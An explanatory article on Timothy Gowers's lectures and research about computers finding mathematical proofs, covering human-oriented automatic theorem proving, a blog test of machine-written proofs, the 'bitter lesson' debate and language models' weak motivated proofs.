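# Timothy Gowers's lectures on computers and mathematical proof

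## Which lectures has Gowers given on computers and proof, and what question do they share?

Timothy Gowers is a British mathematician who works mainly in combinatorics, the study of finite structures such as networks and sets of whole numbers. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. He has spent most of his career at Cambridge, and in 2020 he took up the chair of combinatorics at the Collège de France in Paris (Collège de France, *Timothy Gowers*). At Cambridge he also leads a research group on automatic theorem proving, which tries to get computers to prove given statements without human help. The Astera Institute, a private funder, initially funded the group for about three years, with places for up to three PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers (Gowers, *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*). When the group started, he had been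 lecturing on the subject for about a decade, to audiences ranging from school pupils to specialists in machine learning.

### Checking a proof and finding one

A proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true, and mathematicians prize proofs partly because other people can check them. A short example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which Tony Mann (2013) presented to a public audience at Gresham College in London in *Proof by Computer and Proof by Human*. If there were only finitely many primes, they could all be listed. Multiplying them together and adding 1 would give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. But every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor, so the new number must have one that is missing from the list, which means the list was incomplete. Starting from 2, 3, 5 and 7, this method gives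 211, which is itself prime. Starting from 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, it gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of those factors is on the list.

This argument takes a minute or two to check but is harder to find, because the theorem mentions neither multiplication nor adding 1, and somebody had to think of that particular number. A computer could in principle try every sequence of moves. If it has ten legal moves at each point, there are a million sequences to try for a six-move proof and a trillion for a twelve-move proof. Researchers call all the sequences a prover could try its search space, and for any interesting theorem that space is far too big to search blindly.

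With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or another program writes a proof in a formal language, and the computer checks it line by line (Buzzard, 2026, *AI and the formalisation of mathematics*). Someone who enters Euclid's proof has to define the new number, show that dividing it by any listed prime leaves a remainder of 1, and then prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, or cite a proof already in the program's library. A human reader would accept that last claim without a proof. Proof assistants, also called interactive theorem provers, can check very long arguments. Mann's lecture gives the example of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result in algebra whose original proof of 1962 ran to 255 pages. In 2012 a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a version that the proof assistant Coq could check. The computer didn't have to discover the main argument, which Walter Feit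 and John Thompson had already supplied.

An automatic theorem prover has to find a proof by itself. Its user supplies a statement and some axioms, and the program looks for a chain of logical steps from the axioms to the statement (Freiberger and Thomas, *The future of proof*, 2015). To prove Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, for example, it would have to come up with the idea of multiplying a finite list of primes together and adding 1. The best-known success of the older programs came in 1996, when a computer settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. Gowers cited this result in the abstract of his Microsoft lecture, *What are the Prospects for Automatic Theorem Proving?* (2015), but called progress in general disappointing.

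Computers had also helped with famous proofs in a more limited way. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours suffice for any map, they devised the strategy themselves and used a computer to check almost 2,000 configurations. Gowers's lectures concern the more ambitious case in which the computer also finds the strategy.

A later approach uses language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers often train them further to reason and solve problems. A language model asked to prove Euclid's theorem will write a paragraph much like the one above, because its training text contains many versions of the argument. This process doesn't guarantee that every step is right, so a person or a proof assistant still has to check the result. By the definition given earlier, a language model that proves an unfamiliar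 theorem unaided is doing automatic theorem proving, though it works very differently from a program that searches through logical steps. *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer* (2025), a survey written for mathematicians, covers automated and interactive provers in one section and language models in another. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports.

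### The lectures

Gowers gave at least three of these talks in the spring and early summer of 2012. The first was a named lecture at the National University of Ireland in Maynooth. In its abstract, in NUI Maynooth's *Berkeley Lecture 2012* (2012), he described the widespread view that computers can only do what people tell them to do, so if a computer solves a mathematical problem, a programmer must have had all the interesting ideas beforehand. If that is correct, he wrote, there is a boundary between the routine tasks that suit computers and research. In June he gave a seminar with a similar title, *Will computers ever become mathematical researchers?* (2012), at the Isaac Newton Institute, a Cambridge centre for mathematical research, but no abstract of it survives.

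Two weeks later he spoke to nearly 900 people in London. The audience included academics, university students, teachers, school pupils and members of the public, according to the London Mathematical Society's *Popular Lectures* (2012). A listener's blog post, *The LMS Popular Lectures* (2012), says he spoke about the possibility of computers becoming mathematicians. It connects this subject with the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, which was also the theme of Roger Penrose's lecture that evening. A repeat in Birmingham was due in September.

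He addressed the same doubt in 2015 at Dickinson College in Pennsylvania, when he received its Joseph Priestley Award. According to the abstract in the Clarke Forum's *Timothy Gowers* (2015), people often regard mathematical problem-solving as mysterious and dependent on flashes of inspiration from nowhere, and Gowers would argue that "it is nothing of the kind". In 2025 he spoke to a general audience again, at the Collège de France's opening symposium of the academic year, held on 16 and 17 October according to the programme, *Formes de l'intelligence* (2025). In the abstract of *What impact will AI have on mathematics over the next few years?* he took it as given that AI had already produced entire proofs unaided, and proposed to discuss its current limits.

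Gowers has also lectured to specialists. In the abstract of *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* (2017), a talk for the Newton Institute's Big Proof meeting, he promised a close analysis of a few problems of varying difficulty, with attention to how people reduce the search space. He placed the talk in the tradition of George Pólya, the Hungarian mathematician who wrote *How to Solve It*, but with the aim of teaching computers rather than people. When Big Proof met again in June 2025, he planned to report his own group's work, according to the abstract of *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?* The human-oriented approach means designing a program to find proofs as people do. In March 2026, back at the Newton Institute, he devoted much of *Towards a database of motivated proofs* (2026) to a live demonstration of software built mainly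 by Anand Tadipatri, a member of the group.

Judging by their abstracts, the general lectures are about whether a machine could do mathematics at all and what would follow if it could, while the workshop talks cover particular problems, methods and programs. The division is loose. Although the Microsoft lecture was part of a public series, Gowers planned to use it to compare two ways of building a prover and to describe preliminary work with his collaborator Mohan Ganesalingam. The 2017 workshop abstract opens with a forecast about computers overtaking people.

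Several other talks have titles but no abstracts. Gowers gave *Will Automatic Theorem Proving Ever Help Mathematicians?* (2016) at the launch of CCIMI, a Cambridge centre for the mathematics of information. He recorded *How Will Interactive Theorem Provers Develop?* (2022) in advance for a workshop at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and then took live questions. He gave *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* (2025), about large language models (LLMs), at a meeting at IHES, a research institute near Paris. He also spoke at the 2022 Computer Guided Mathematics Symposium, hosted by G-Research, a quantitative research firm. The firm's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers* (2023) includes a transcript of a conversation from before that talk, but not of the talk itself.

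| Date | Title | Venue | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2012 | *Will computers ever be able to do mathematical research?* | NUI Maynooth | Not stated | Abstract |
| 13 June 2012 | *Will computers ever become mathematical researchers?* | Newton Institute, Cambridge | Seminar | Title only |
| 26 June 2012 | *Can anything be salvaged from the wreckage of Hilbert…* | Institute of Education, London | General, nearly 900 people | Title and listeners' reports |
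| 26 March 2015 | *Can Computers Be Mathematicians?* | Dickinson College, Pennsylvania | General | Abstract; entry in the host's video section |
| 1 October 2015 | *What are the Prospects for Automatic Theorem Proving?* | Microsoft Research, Cambridge | Public, by registration | Abstract |
| November 2016 | *Will Automatic Theorem Proving Ever Help Mathematicians?* | CCIMI launch, Cambridge | Not stated | 40-minute recording |
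| 28 July 2017 | *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?* | Big Proof, Newton Institute | Specialists | Abstract; 92-minute recording |
| 2022 | *How Will Interactive Theorem Provers Develop?* | ICML workshop on human-machine collaboration | Machine-learning researchers | Title; pre-recorded talk |
| 2022 | Talk on automatic theorem proving | Computer Guided Mathematics Symposium | G-Research staff and guests | Interview transcript; host's link to recordings |
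| 22 May 2025 | *Why are LLMs not Better at Finding Proofs?* | IHES | Researchers | Video |
| 13 June 2025 | *What role is there, if any, for human-oriented automatic theorem proving today?* | Big Proof, Newton Institute | Specialists | Abstract; playlist of the meeting's talks |
| 16 October 2025 | *What impact will AI have on mathematics over the next few years?* | Collège de France, Paris | Open to all | Abstract |
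| 31 March 2026 | *Towards a database of motivated proofs* | Newton Institute, Cambridge | Seminar | Abstract |

The day of the June 2025 talk comes from Thomas Browning's *Recordings* (2025), a chat thread in which participants listed the week's speakers and linked to the videos. Gowers may well have given other talks on the subject, including some since March 2026.

He has also sat on panels. In the spring of 2015 he joined a debate on the future of proof at the British (Applied) Mathematics Colloquium, and Freiberger and Thomas reported what he argued. He later sat on panels at two machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, but the programmes show only that he took part. The ICLR panel was a *Panel Discussion* (2021) at a workshop on mathematical reasoning in general artificial intelligence. The NeurIPS panel, with Talia Ringer, Armando Solar-Lezama, Yuhuai Wu and Mateja Jamnik, was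 part of MathAI 2023 and took place on 15 December 2023. He also took part in a *Discussion* (2026) with Fenner Tanswell and others on the afternoon of his March 2026 talk.

Gowers's role in a prominent workshop held by the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM) in Los Angeles from 13 to 17 February 2023 is unclear. IPAM's *Machine Assisted Proofs* (2023) gives the workshop's aim as bringing mathematicians and computer scientists together to apply proof assistants, automated provers and machine learning to pure mathematics. The lead organiser, Terence Tao, posted notes on the talks as they happened. They do not mention Gowers as a speaker or as a member of the panel, which consisted of Emily Riehl, Akshay Venkatesh and Sophie Morel. He may have helped to organise the workshop, but the notes do not show whether he did.

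Two lectures fall just outside the subject. The Collège de France's press kit for his inaugural lecture in Paris, *Dossier de presse / Leçon inaugurale* (2021), connects his chair with artificial intelligence and proof by computer, but the abstract of the lecture, *Combinatorics*, is about combinatorics and its links with other fields. In June 2022 he spoke in Amiens for the French Mathematical Society on how to discover a long and complex proof, again drawing on Pólya. The poster, *Comment découvrir une démonstration pourtant longue et complexe* (2022), does not mention computers.

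### The question they share

In the 2022 interview, Gowers said his group would first "examine very, very carefully the process by which human beings" solve problems and find proofs. They would then try to understand that process well enough to program a computer to do the same. The lectures share the same two-part question of what mathematicians do when they find a proof and whether anyone can write it down as a program.

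Euclid's theorem suggests what an answer might look like. The usual presentation introduces the product plus 1 without explanation, and the reader sees why it works only afterwards. Someone looking for the proof could reach it by steps that each have a reason. They need a number that no prime on the list divides. One way to make sure that a prime does not divide a number is to arrange for a remainder of 1. To get that remainder for every prime on the list, they can add 1 to a common multiple of the primes, and the simplest one to write down is their product. Each step narrows down what to try next, so there is no need to go through a million sequences. Gowers calls a presentation that makes clear where the ideas come from a motivated proof.

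At the 2015 colloquium, Gowers observed that finished proofs give little clue to how mathematicians discovered them, and that understanding how ideas develop "is what we do when we're having coffee with friends", as Freiberger and Thomas quote him. To make the second part of the question seem less hopeless, he asked the audience to think of a student who works hard but is not especially bright. An experienced teacher might feel able to describe formally how such a student finds a proof, and he suggested that getting a computer to find one is a fairly similar problem. In the abstract of the March 2026 talk, he wrote that definitions and lemmas in the published literature seem to come out of nowhere and prove useful only much later. He added that this makes it hard for people to learn how to do research, and that it is also a problem for AI systems trained on the same literature.

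## Why did he want computers to find proofs the way people do?

Gowers summarized his argument in the abstract of his 2015 Microsoft lecture. He wrote that many problems an averagely good undergraduate can solve were far beyond the best automatic provers, and that the field seemed to have reached an impasse on one class of problems. The machine-oriented approach, which relies on the computer's superior speed and memory, was then more fashionable, but he would argue that getting past the impasse required a return to the human-oriented approach.

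He had set out his reasons two years earlier in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013), written with Mohan Ganesalingam, a computational linguist who had first trained as a mathematician. They argued that large searches cannot find most of the proofs that mathematicians care about. People find them with very little searching, so anyone who wants a program to do the same should study how people do it.

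### Why faster computers are not enough

The search for a proof is like a tree with a branch for every possible move. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates the time a simple search takes as T ~ b^D, where b is the number of choices at each step and D is the number of steps in the proof. With ten choices at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. Programmers can reduce b by discarding moves that look unpromising, but they may discard one that the shortest proof needs, leaving only longer proofs to find.

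Researchers ran into this problem early. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, Dean and Naibo quote the Lighthill Report of 1973, a British review of AI research, which said this "combinatorial explosion" cancelled out the gains from faster computers. According to Ganesalingam and Gowers, the explosion is hard to avoid because solving one mathematical problem usually raises others, which raise more. If a program searches widely at every level, the searches multiply. Ganesalingam and Gowers thought it "highly plausible" that nobody could build a prover for complicated proofs without a deep understanding of how people keep their searches small.

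Researchers had tried the human-oriented approach decades earlier. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built the Logic Theory Machine after studying how they themselves proved theorems. Most researchers turned away from such methods when John Alan Robinson introduced resolution, a single rule of inference that worked far better than anything before it. Resolution requires the program to rewrite statements in a form that people find hard to read, and they often cannot follow the proofs it produces. In the 1970s Woody Bledsoe, at the University of Texas, went back to human methods after finding that resolution struggled with problems that people find easy. With two students he wrote a program that could prove, for example, that the limit of a product is the product of the limits. Funding for this kind of work then fell sharply, and many of Bledsoe's students had to move into other fields.

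### Why the Robbins proof did not change his mind

The Robbins conjecture is a difficult case for this argument because a machine-oriented program settled it. The conjecture was that any algebra obeying a particular axiom must be a Boolean algebra, the kind of algebra that describes "and", "or" and "not". It had been open for six decades when William McCune's program EQP found a proof in 1996, using eight days of computer time. Ganesalingam and Gowers considered whether theorem proving might turn out like chess, where a computer's brute force beats a grandmaster's skill at recognising patterns.

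They replied that the two approaches suit different kinds of proof. The Robbins proof is a series of somewhat arbitrary steps, and nothing partway through shows that the prover is getting closer to the end. Without such clues, the prover has little choice but to run a huge search, although they allowed that someone might one day find a more conceptual argument. Dean and Naibo also class the Robbins proof as brute force, because the mathematical content of the problem did not guide the search.

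For most proofs that mathematicians find, it is possible to explain where the ideas came from. Often the prover looks for an intermediate statement that follows from the assumptions and leads to the conclusion. A first guess may be unhelpful, and understanding why it fails suggests a better one. Ganesalingam and Gowers called it almost a truism that human methods would help a program find proofs of this kind. That claim is fair but too weak for the argument, because it leaves open whether a program could find the same proofs in another way, for instance by learning from many examples which moves look promising.

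### What cuts down the search

In his 2017 Big Proof talk, Gowers discussed how people keep their searches for proofs small. He predicted in the abstract that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades, but he did not name the problems he would analyse. The 2013 paper does include a worked example of this kind of analysis.

The example comes from group theory. A group is a set whose elements can be multiplied together. It has an identity element e, which behaves like the number 1, and every element b has an inverse b⁻¹ such that bb⁻¹ = e. Suppose S is a collection of elements of a group, and whenever x and y are in S, so is xy⁻¹. The problem is to prove that whenever b is in S, so is b⁻¹.

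In the 1970s Raymond Reiter wrote a program that solved this problem by working backwards. To show that b⁻¹ is in S, it looked for x and y in S with xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It took the conditions in the order given. The only element known to be in S was b, so it set x = b and y = b, and then had to prove that bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹. It tested this equation in a small group with four elements, found it was false and gave up that choice. It then started from the equation xy⁻¹ = b⁻¹ and chose x = e and y = b. This required showing that e is in S, which follows from bb⁻¹ = e.

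The program needed only one wrong turn, but Ganesalingam and Gowers thought that no human mathematician would have taken it. They drew several lessons from the difference:

- People often start with the hardest condition. Here that is the equation, and the natural way to satisfy it nearly solves the problem.
- They simplify a statement before deciding whether to believe it. The equation bb⁻¹ = b⁻¹ reduces to b = e, which would mean that S could contain nothing except the identity.
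- They assume that a simple general statement is almost certainly false if it is not obviously true.
- They make a deduction when it is the only one available. Since b is the only known element of S, the assumption about S can give only bb⁻¹ = e, so it is worth writing down that e is in S before seeing what use it will be.

With the last of these, the proof takes two lines: e is in S, and therefore eb⁻¹ = b⁻¹ is in S. This saves little in a problem this small, but the authors argued that someone satisfied with Reiter's program would never notice these techniques, which might matter a great deal in a harder problem.

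The example also shows how such work extends Pólya's. *How to Solve It* encourages readers to ask whether they know a related problem. A student who follows this advice already has some sense of which problems are related and which are worth trying, but a programmer has to spell that out and explain why a statement that mathematicians call obviously false is obviously false. Gowers (2023) later described such judgments as a fundamental part of research, because mathematicians have limited time and must decide which statements are likely to be true and which are likely to have easy proofs.

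### A program that never goes back

Ganesalingam and Gowers spent three years working out how a human-oriented program should behave, and then about three weeks writing one. They let it do only what a good mathematician would do. It solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, which are sets with a distance between any two points. Existing programs could solve problems of this difficulty, but unlike them, this one wrote up its solutions in ordinary mathematical English.

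At each stage the program has a list of hypotheses, which it can assume, and a list of targets, which it has to prove. It also has a small library of definitions and standard facts. It goes down a fixed list of types of move, makes the first one it can, then starts again from the top. Safe moves come before risky ones on the list. Splitting "x is in both A and B" into two statements loses no information, so it comes early. Replacing a term by its definition comes later, because it can rule out a shorter argument that uses the term as it stands.

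The program never backtracks, meaning that it never undoes a move to try another. Gowers and Ganesalingam restricted it to what they called routine problems, which an experienced mathematician can solve easily without backtracking. They reasoned that if a program has to backtrack on one of these, its designers have missed something about how people solve it. Avoiding backtracking also makes failures easier to study. They explained on Gowers's blog that the program takes a few sensible steps and stops when it is stuck, whereas another program might produce pages of garbage. They knew that people backtrack constantly on harder problems, and they left that difficulty for later.

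One of the program's problems was to prove that the intersection of two open sets is open. A set is open if, for each point x in it, there is a positive distance such that every point closer to x than that is also in the set. The intersection of two sets A and B, written A ∩ B, consists of the points in both. The program proceeds as follows.

1. Its hypotheses are that A and B are open, and its target is that A ∩ B is open. No deduction is available yet, so it expands the definition in the target. It takes a point x in A ∩ B and now has to find a positive distance δ such that every point y within δ of x is in A ∩ B.
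2. It splits the statement that x is in A ∩ B into two, that x is in A and that x is in B.
3. Since A is open, there is a distance η such that every point within η of x is in A. Since B is open, there is a distance θ that does the same for B. The program deletes the hypotheses it has used up.
4. It has no more deductions to make from the hypotheses, so it "suspends" δ, which means that it carries on as if it had chosen δ and leaves the value until later. It takes a point y within δ of x and has to show that y is in A and in B.
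5. Working backwards, it replaces these targets with new ones, that y is within η of x and within θ of x.
6. Using a library fact about inequalities, it reduces the targets to δ ≤ η and δ ≤ θ.
7. The library contains a standard solution for this, which is to let δ be the smaller of η and θ.

For example, if η is 0.3 and θ is 0.5, then δ is 0.3. The program never tries out values of δ, because the earlier steps show what δ must satisfy before the program has to choose it.

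This order of moves does not always work so well. When the problem is to prove that the intersection of two subgroups (smaller groups inside a group) is itself a subgroup, the program can make irrelevant deductions about inverses instead of dealing with products. The authors planned to fix this by changing the rules. The program also could not handle proofs by contradiction, because they did not yet understand what prompts a mathematician to try one.

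For the write-up, each type of move has a sentence template, and the program fills in the details and puts the sentences in order. A second stage removes repetition. For example, if one sentence has just established that x is in A, the next begins "Therefore, since A is open" and does not mention x again. The text follows the program's steps in order. The authors wanted this because a program could otherwise find a proof by a long mechanical search and then write a readable summary that leaves out the search.

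### Could readers tell?

In March 2013 Gowers and his co-author tested the program's write-ups on readers of Gowers's blog. They asked an undergraduate and a PhD student to write proofs for five problems that the program had solved, without saying what the proofs were for. Gowers posted all 15 proofs, with the three for each problem in random order, and asked readers to comment and to mark them for clarity and style. He held back the comments until the end so that readers would not influence one another. Nobody suggested that a computer had written any of the proofs. Readers preferred a human write-up for most of the problems, and one complaint was that the program's proofs included long explanations of how it had arrived at choices such as taking the smaller of η and θ.

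In a second post, Gowers revealed that the program had written one proof of each theorem, and he asked readers to identify it. They could say whether they were sure, or that they had no idea. The table gives the final results, calculated from the vote counts that Gowers and Ganesalingam published.

| Problem | Votes | Picked the program | Picked a person | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intersection of two open sets) | 1,260 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
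| 2 (continuous functions and open sets) | 476 | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| 3 | 377 | 43% | 45% | 13% |
| 4 | 322 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 5 | 368 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

Voters did better than the one in three expected from guessing among the three proofs, but not by much. On the first problem, 266 people were sure and right, while 206 were sure and wrong. After a couple of days the news site Hacker News linked to the post and many more people voted, but the proportions stayed broadly the same. The largest shift was on the third problem, where only 49 of the first 152 voters had picked the program, about as many as guessing would produce.

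All the program's proofs ended with the words "we are done", and many readers noticed, which put it at a disadvantage. But the authors did not know how many voters were mathematicians, and people used to reading proofs might have found the program easier to spot. The authors had also adjusted the wording until it read well on their own examples, and they admitted that the program tended to write slightly odd sentences on new problems. They concluded only that the output was not obviously written by a computer. The votes are evidence about style on five easy problems, and they cannot show that the program reasons as people do or that its methods would work on hard problems.

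### Why is mathematics easy?

Gowers returned to the larger puzzle in April 2022, when he announced his Cambridge group and published a 54-page manifesto for it. In the accompanying blog post, he asked why mathematics is easy, in the sense that mathematicians regularly find long and complicated proofs even though the general problem of finding proofs is so hard. Alan Turing's work implies that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. A computer could in principle decide whether a statement has a proof up to a given length by trying every possibility, but this would take far too long. No practical method works for every statement if P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems have no efficient method of solution even though a proposed solution is easy to check.

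Gowers's broad answer was that mathematicians try to settle only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and that the proofs they find have much more structure than the rules of logic require. The group would try to identify which features of these proofs let people find them in a reasonable time, and would study how people manage with so little backtracking. For this reason he wanted to discourage large searches, even ones a computer could easily carry out, unless a human mathematician would need them too. He wrote that letting a program try "silly" options would be "running away from this absolutely central question".

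*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* describes a similar puzzle and offers two possible explanations. People may find only the proofs that are easy to find, or there may be clever ways to prove the statements that come up in practice. The paper takes the view that both are true. Neither explanation implies that a program has to imitate people. If the proofs have a lot of structure, a different method might use it just as well.

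### The bitter lesson

Many AI researchers expected a different method to work better. The computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued that general methods using more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of the task, a pattern he called the bitter lesson. On the day of Gowers's announcement, Zhangir Azerbayev (2022) argued against the project on closely related grounds in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*. He thought that Gowers's questions about human proofs were profound and that work on them would be fruitful, but that an attempt to build a rule-based prover with human ability was exceedingly unlikely to succeed.

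Azerbayev argued that hand-written rules never cover enough cases, because each rule added to handle an exception brings further exceptions. Researchers had met this problem in vision, language and board games, and had made progress by letting programs learn from data. He suggested that such tasks need "illegible" algorithms, which are too complicated for a person to discover and write down. Playing Go well seemed to require one, and he expected finding proofs to be harder still. He also argued that if the way people find proofs were simple enough to describe, mathematics teachers would have described much more of it by now. Books like Pólya's would have started a steady research programme, but students still learn to prove theorems mainly by doing exercises.

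The point about teaching is some evidence, but the lack of progress since Pólya might reflect a lack of effort. Ganesalingam and Gowers had complained in 2013 that mathematicians pay surprisingly little attention to how they think of proofs, and often write papers in a way that hides it. The argument from the history of other fields was harder to answer, and Azerbayev himself saw only a small chance that proofs would turn out to be simpler than Go.

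Gowers had anticipated much of this in his announcement, where he described his approach as "good old-fashioned artificial intelligence", or GOFAI, and agreed that it had fallen out of favour partly for good reasons. Nobody can write down rules that separate pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, for example, but a neural network can learn to do it. But he said machine learning was still weak in areas that matter for mathematics, such as reasoning, learning from a few examples and applying a skill learned on one task to another. He also thought researchers could combine the two approaches, using human-style rules to narrow the next move to a few options and a trained model to choose among them.

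This defence depended partly on what machine learning could not yet do. Gowers soon qualified it in a note added to the post, saying that there had already been progress on some of these weaknesses that he hadn't known about. He argued for human-oriented proving more tentatively in 2025, and in 2026 he conceded some points about the bitter lesson.

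## What did he say about proof assistants and language models?

Gowers kept his Cambridge project separate from both proof assistants and machine learning. On 23 July 2022, three months after announcing the project, he gave a recorded talk on the future of proof assistants to an ICML workshop about how people and machines could work together. There seems to be no public written record of what he argued there or in his MathAI 2023 panel at NeurIPS.

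*Minutes* (Gowers, 2022), his group's notes, shows what he thought of proof assistants at the time. The group first met about half an hour after the announcement. Those present felt that their approach differed so much from formalisation, the work of entering known proofs into a proof assistant, that they should write their own software from scratch. They would publish the design in case anyone wanted to build a version in Lean.

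One difference was in the library of known results. In September 2022 Gowers and two colleagues went through a library for the proof assistant Isabelle and asked which of its results a human-like prover should have. One entry was (succ x − y) − succ z = (x − y) − z, where "succ" means "the next number after". Gowers was fairly sure it should be left out, because someone doing ordinary arithmetic never mentions succ, and someone building arithmetic up from its axioms would prove the fact when they needed it. But he wanted to keep the fact that if x + y ≤ z and y ≥ 0 then x ≤ z, because mathematicians take that small step without comment.

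He also thought that textbooks often state results in a form that hides how to use them. By the mean value theorem, a smooth curve between two points has, somewhere along it, the same slope as the straight line joining them. Undergraduates learn this but don't notice that they can use it to prove that a function with a positive derivative is increasing. Gowers suggested restating the theorem in this form: if the derivative always lies in some interval I, then f(b) − f(a) lies in (b − a)I. The hypothesis then matches the problem, so a program could more easily detect that the theorem applies. A library can therefore be good for checking proofs but give a program little help in finding them.

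### Why weren't language models better at proofs in 2025?

Gowers spoke about proof assistants and language models at IHES on 22 May 2025. The talk is available as a video but has no abstract or transcript, so the failures he showed there are not documented in writing. But he published pieces on the subject five months before the talk and four months after it, and these are the closest written guide to his views.

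The earlier one is a paper on training data by Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024), in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*. Gowers was a co-author and worked on its discussion of motivated proofs with Jacob Loader. One of its examples is Cantor's theorem. Suppose a function f assigns to each element of a set X some subset of X. The theorem says that f always misses at least one subset, even if X is infinite. The usual proof is short:

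> Let D be the set of all x in X that are not in f(x). Suppose that D = f(y) for some y. If y is in D, then y is not in f(y), which is D. If y is not in D, then y is not in f(y), so y is in D. Both cases are contradictory, so no y satisfies f(y) = D.

For example, let X contain 1, 2 and 3, and let f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {3} and f(3) = {1, 3}. Only 2 is missing from its own subset, so D = {2}, which is not one of the three. The proof is correct, but a reader may well wonder how anyone thought of D. A motivated proof reaches the same set by looking for it:

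> We want a subset D that differs from f(y) for every y. We don't yet know what D is, so we write it as the set of all x with some property P, to be chosen later. To show that D differs from f(y), it is enough to find an element that is in one and not the other. The only element available is y, so we try y. This works if y is in f(y) and lacks property P, or if y is not in f(y) and has property P. One of these always holds if P is the property "x is not in f(x)", so we choose that.

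In late 2024 Frieder and colleagues asked two language models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B, for motivated proofs of five elementary results, including this one. For each result they explained the idea and supplied motivated proofs of the other four. They asked twice, the second time adding unmotivated proofs as examples of what to avoid. If a proof still had an unexplained step, they pointed it out and gave the model one chance to fix it.

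The models often produced what the paper calls pseudo-motivations. In o1-preview's proof of Cantor's theorem, the crucial question of whether x belongs to f(x) was introduced with the words "An important question arises", with no explanation of why anyone would ask it. Llama's proof stated both that x was in its subset and that it was not, then arrived at the usual set anyway. Frieder and colleagues thought this was to be expected from a model that had seen the result in training and was making up reasons for it afterwards. The models did better on a problem in number theory, where o1-preview gave a motivated proof both times and Llama did so once.

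o1-preview was also better than Llama at recognising motivated proofs. When the researchers showed the models unmotivated proofs written by a machine, o1-preview rejected them in 13 of 15 trials and Llama in only 3. These proofs were failed attempts at motivated ones, and their length and chatty style may have misled Llama. When asked to choose the motivated proof from a pair, o1-preview was right 43 times out of 48 and Llama 37 times. The paper calls these tests preliminary. They used only five problems, so they are weak evidence about language models in general, and weaker still about later models.

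The second piece, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, is a post from 22 September 2025 on Gowers's Weblog. Gowers wrote that when he asked a language model to prove something too difficult for it, the model tended to imitate a typical mathematics paper, producing a surprising object and later an argument that the object did what was required. Unlike the argument in a good paper, the model's would turn out on close reading to be wrong. He thought that training on text gives a model no easy way to avoid this, because a false argument can look very much like a true one, especially when it leaves out details.

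He traced the problem to the data. Papers present the object that worked and leave out the failed attempts, what the author learned from them, and the reasoning that came before the first attempt. For example, the author might have first realized that no Abelian group (one where the order of multiplication does not matter) can have the required property, and so searched only among non-Abelian groups. A model trained on such papers learns to "guess and check", making an intelligent guess, testing it, and guessing again if it fails. Gowers admitted that this worked surprisingly often. Models had answered questions he expected to be hard, though their answers gave him the impression that they were using techniques they had seen before.

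He therefore predicted that progress would plateau if developers kept to their current approaches. He expected models to become very good at problems that an expert in the relevant area would find fairly straightforward, but to struggle with research problems. He added that his view might change because the subject was moving fast.

AI's ability to do mathematics had already improved a good deal that year. On 1 April, in an online discussion (Rute and Buzzard, 2025), Kevin Buzzard pointed to a paper in which language models performed "abysmally" on a relatively straightforward mathematical task. In July, Gadgil (2025) reported in *AI for Mathematics* that the best public models had not reached even bronze-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but he soon added a note that his post was out of date. By 21 July an AI tool had reached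 gold-medal standard. That day Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, posted a comment by the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the result immensely impressive but pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Gowers's prediction in September relied on much the same distinction.

### A more tentative case for studying people

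Gowers spoke at the second Big Proof meeting on 13 June 2025, between the IHES talk and the blog post. In the abstract, published by the Isaac Newton Institute, he wrote that at the previous meeting, in 2017, he had argued that researchers should not neglect the human-oriented approach, even though the machine-oriented one was in fashion. He said developments in AI had since "greatly changed" the discussion, and he would now argue "more tentatively" that understanding how mathematicians find proofs was still worth significant effort.

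His summary makes the 2017 talk sound more like a defence of an unfashionable method than its abstract did. Gowers opened the abstract with his forecast that computers would overtake people, and planned to spend most of the talk analysing example problems. The two descriptions are compatible, since he hoped the analysis would help computers overtake people. By 2025 he was writing that people "used to" contrast human-oriented proving with machines that exploited speed and memory. Language models fit neither category well, because they learn from human writing but nobody designed them to follow the steps people take to find proofs.

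He also promised to report on his group's work, but the abstract does not identify it. One of the group's papers from that year, *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements* by Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, describes a program that generalises proofs. A user gives it a theorem, a proof and a number that appears in them. Given a proof that √17 is irrational (not a ratio of two whole numbers), the program works out that the proof depends on no property of 17 except that it is prime. It then returns the theorem that √n is irrational for every prime n, with a proof.

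Replacing every 17 with n is enough in that case, but not in most. Consider the theorem that √17 + 17 is irrational. An earlier method, published by Olivier Pons in 2000, would replace both 17s with the same letter, giving the theorem that √p + p is irrational for every prime p. But the proof never uses the fact that the two numbers are equal. The new program starts by putting a separate placeholder wherever the number occurs, and turns any facts the proof needs about that number into hypotheses. It looks for other numbers that depend on the one it has replaced. Finally, it merges placeholders that the proof requires to be equal. The result here is that √p + n is irrational for any prime p and any whole number n.

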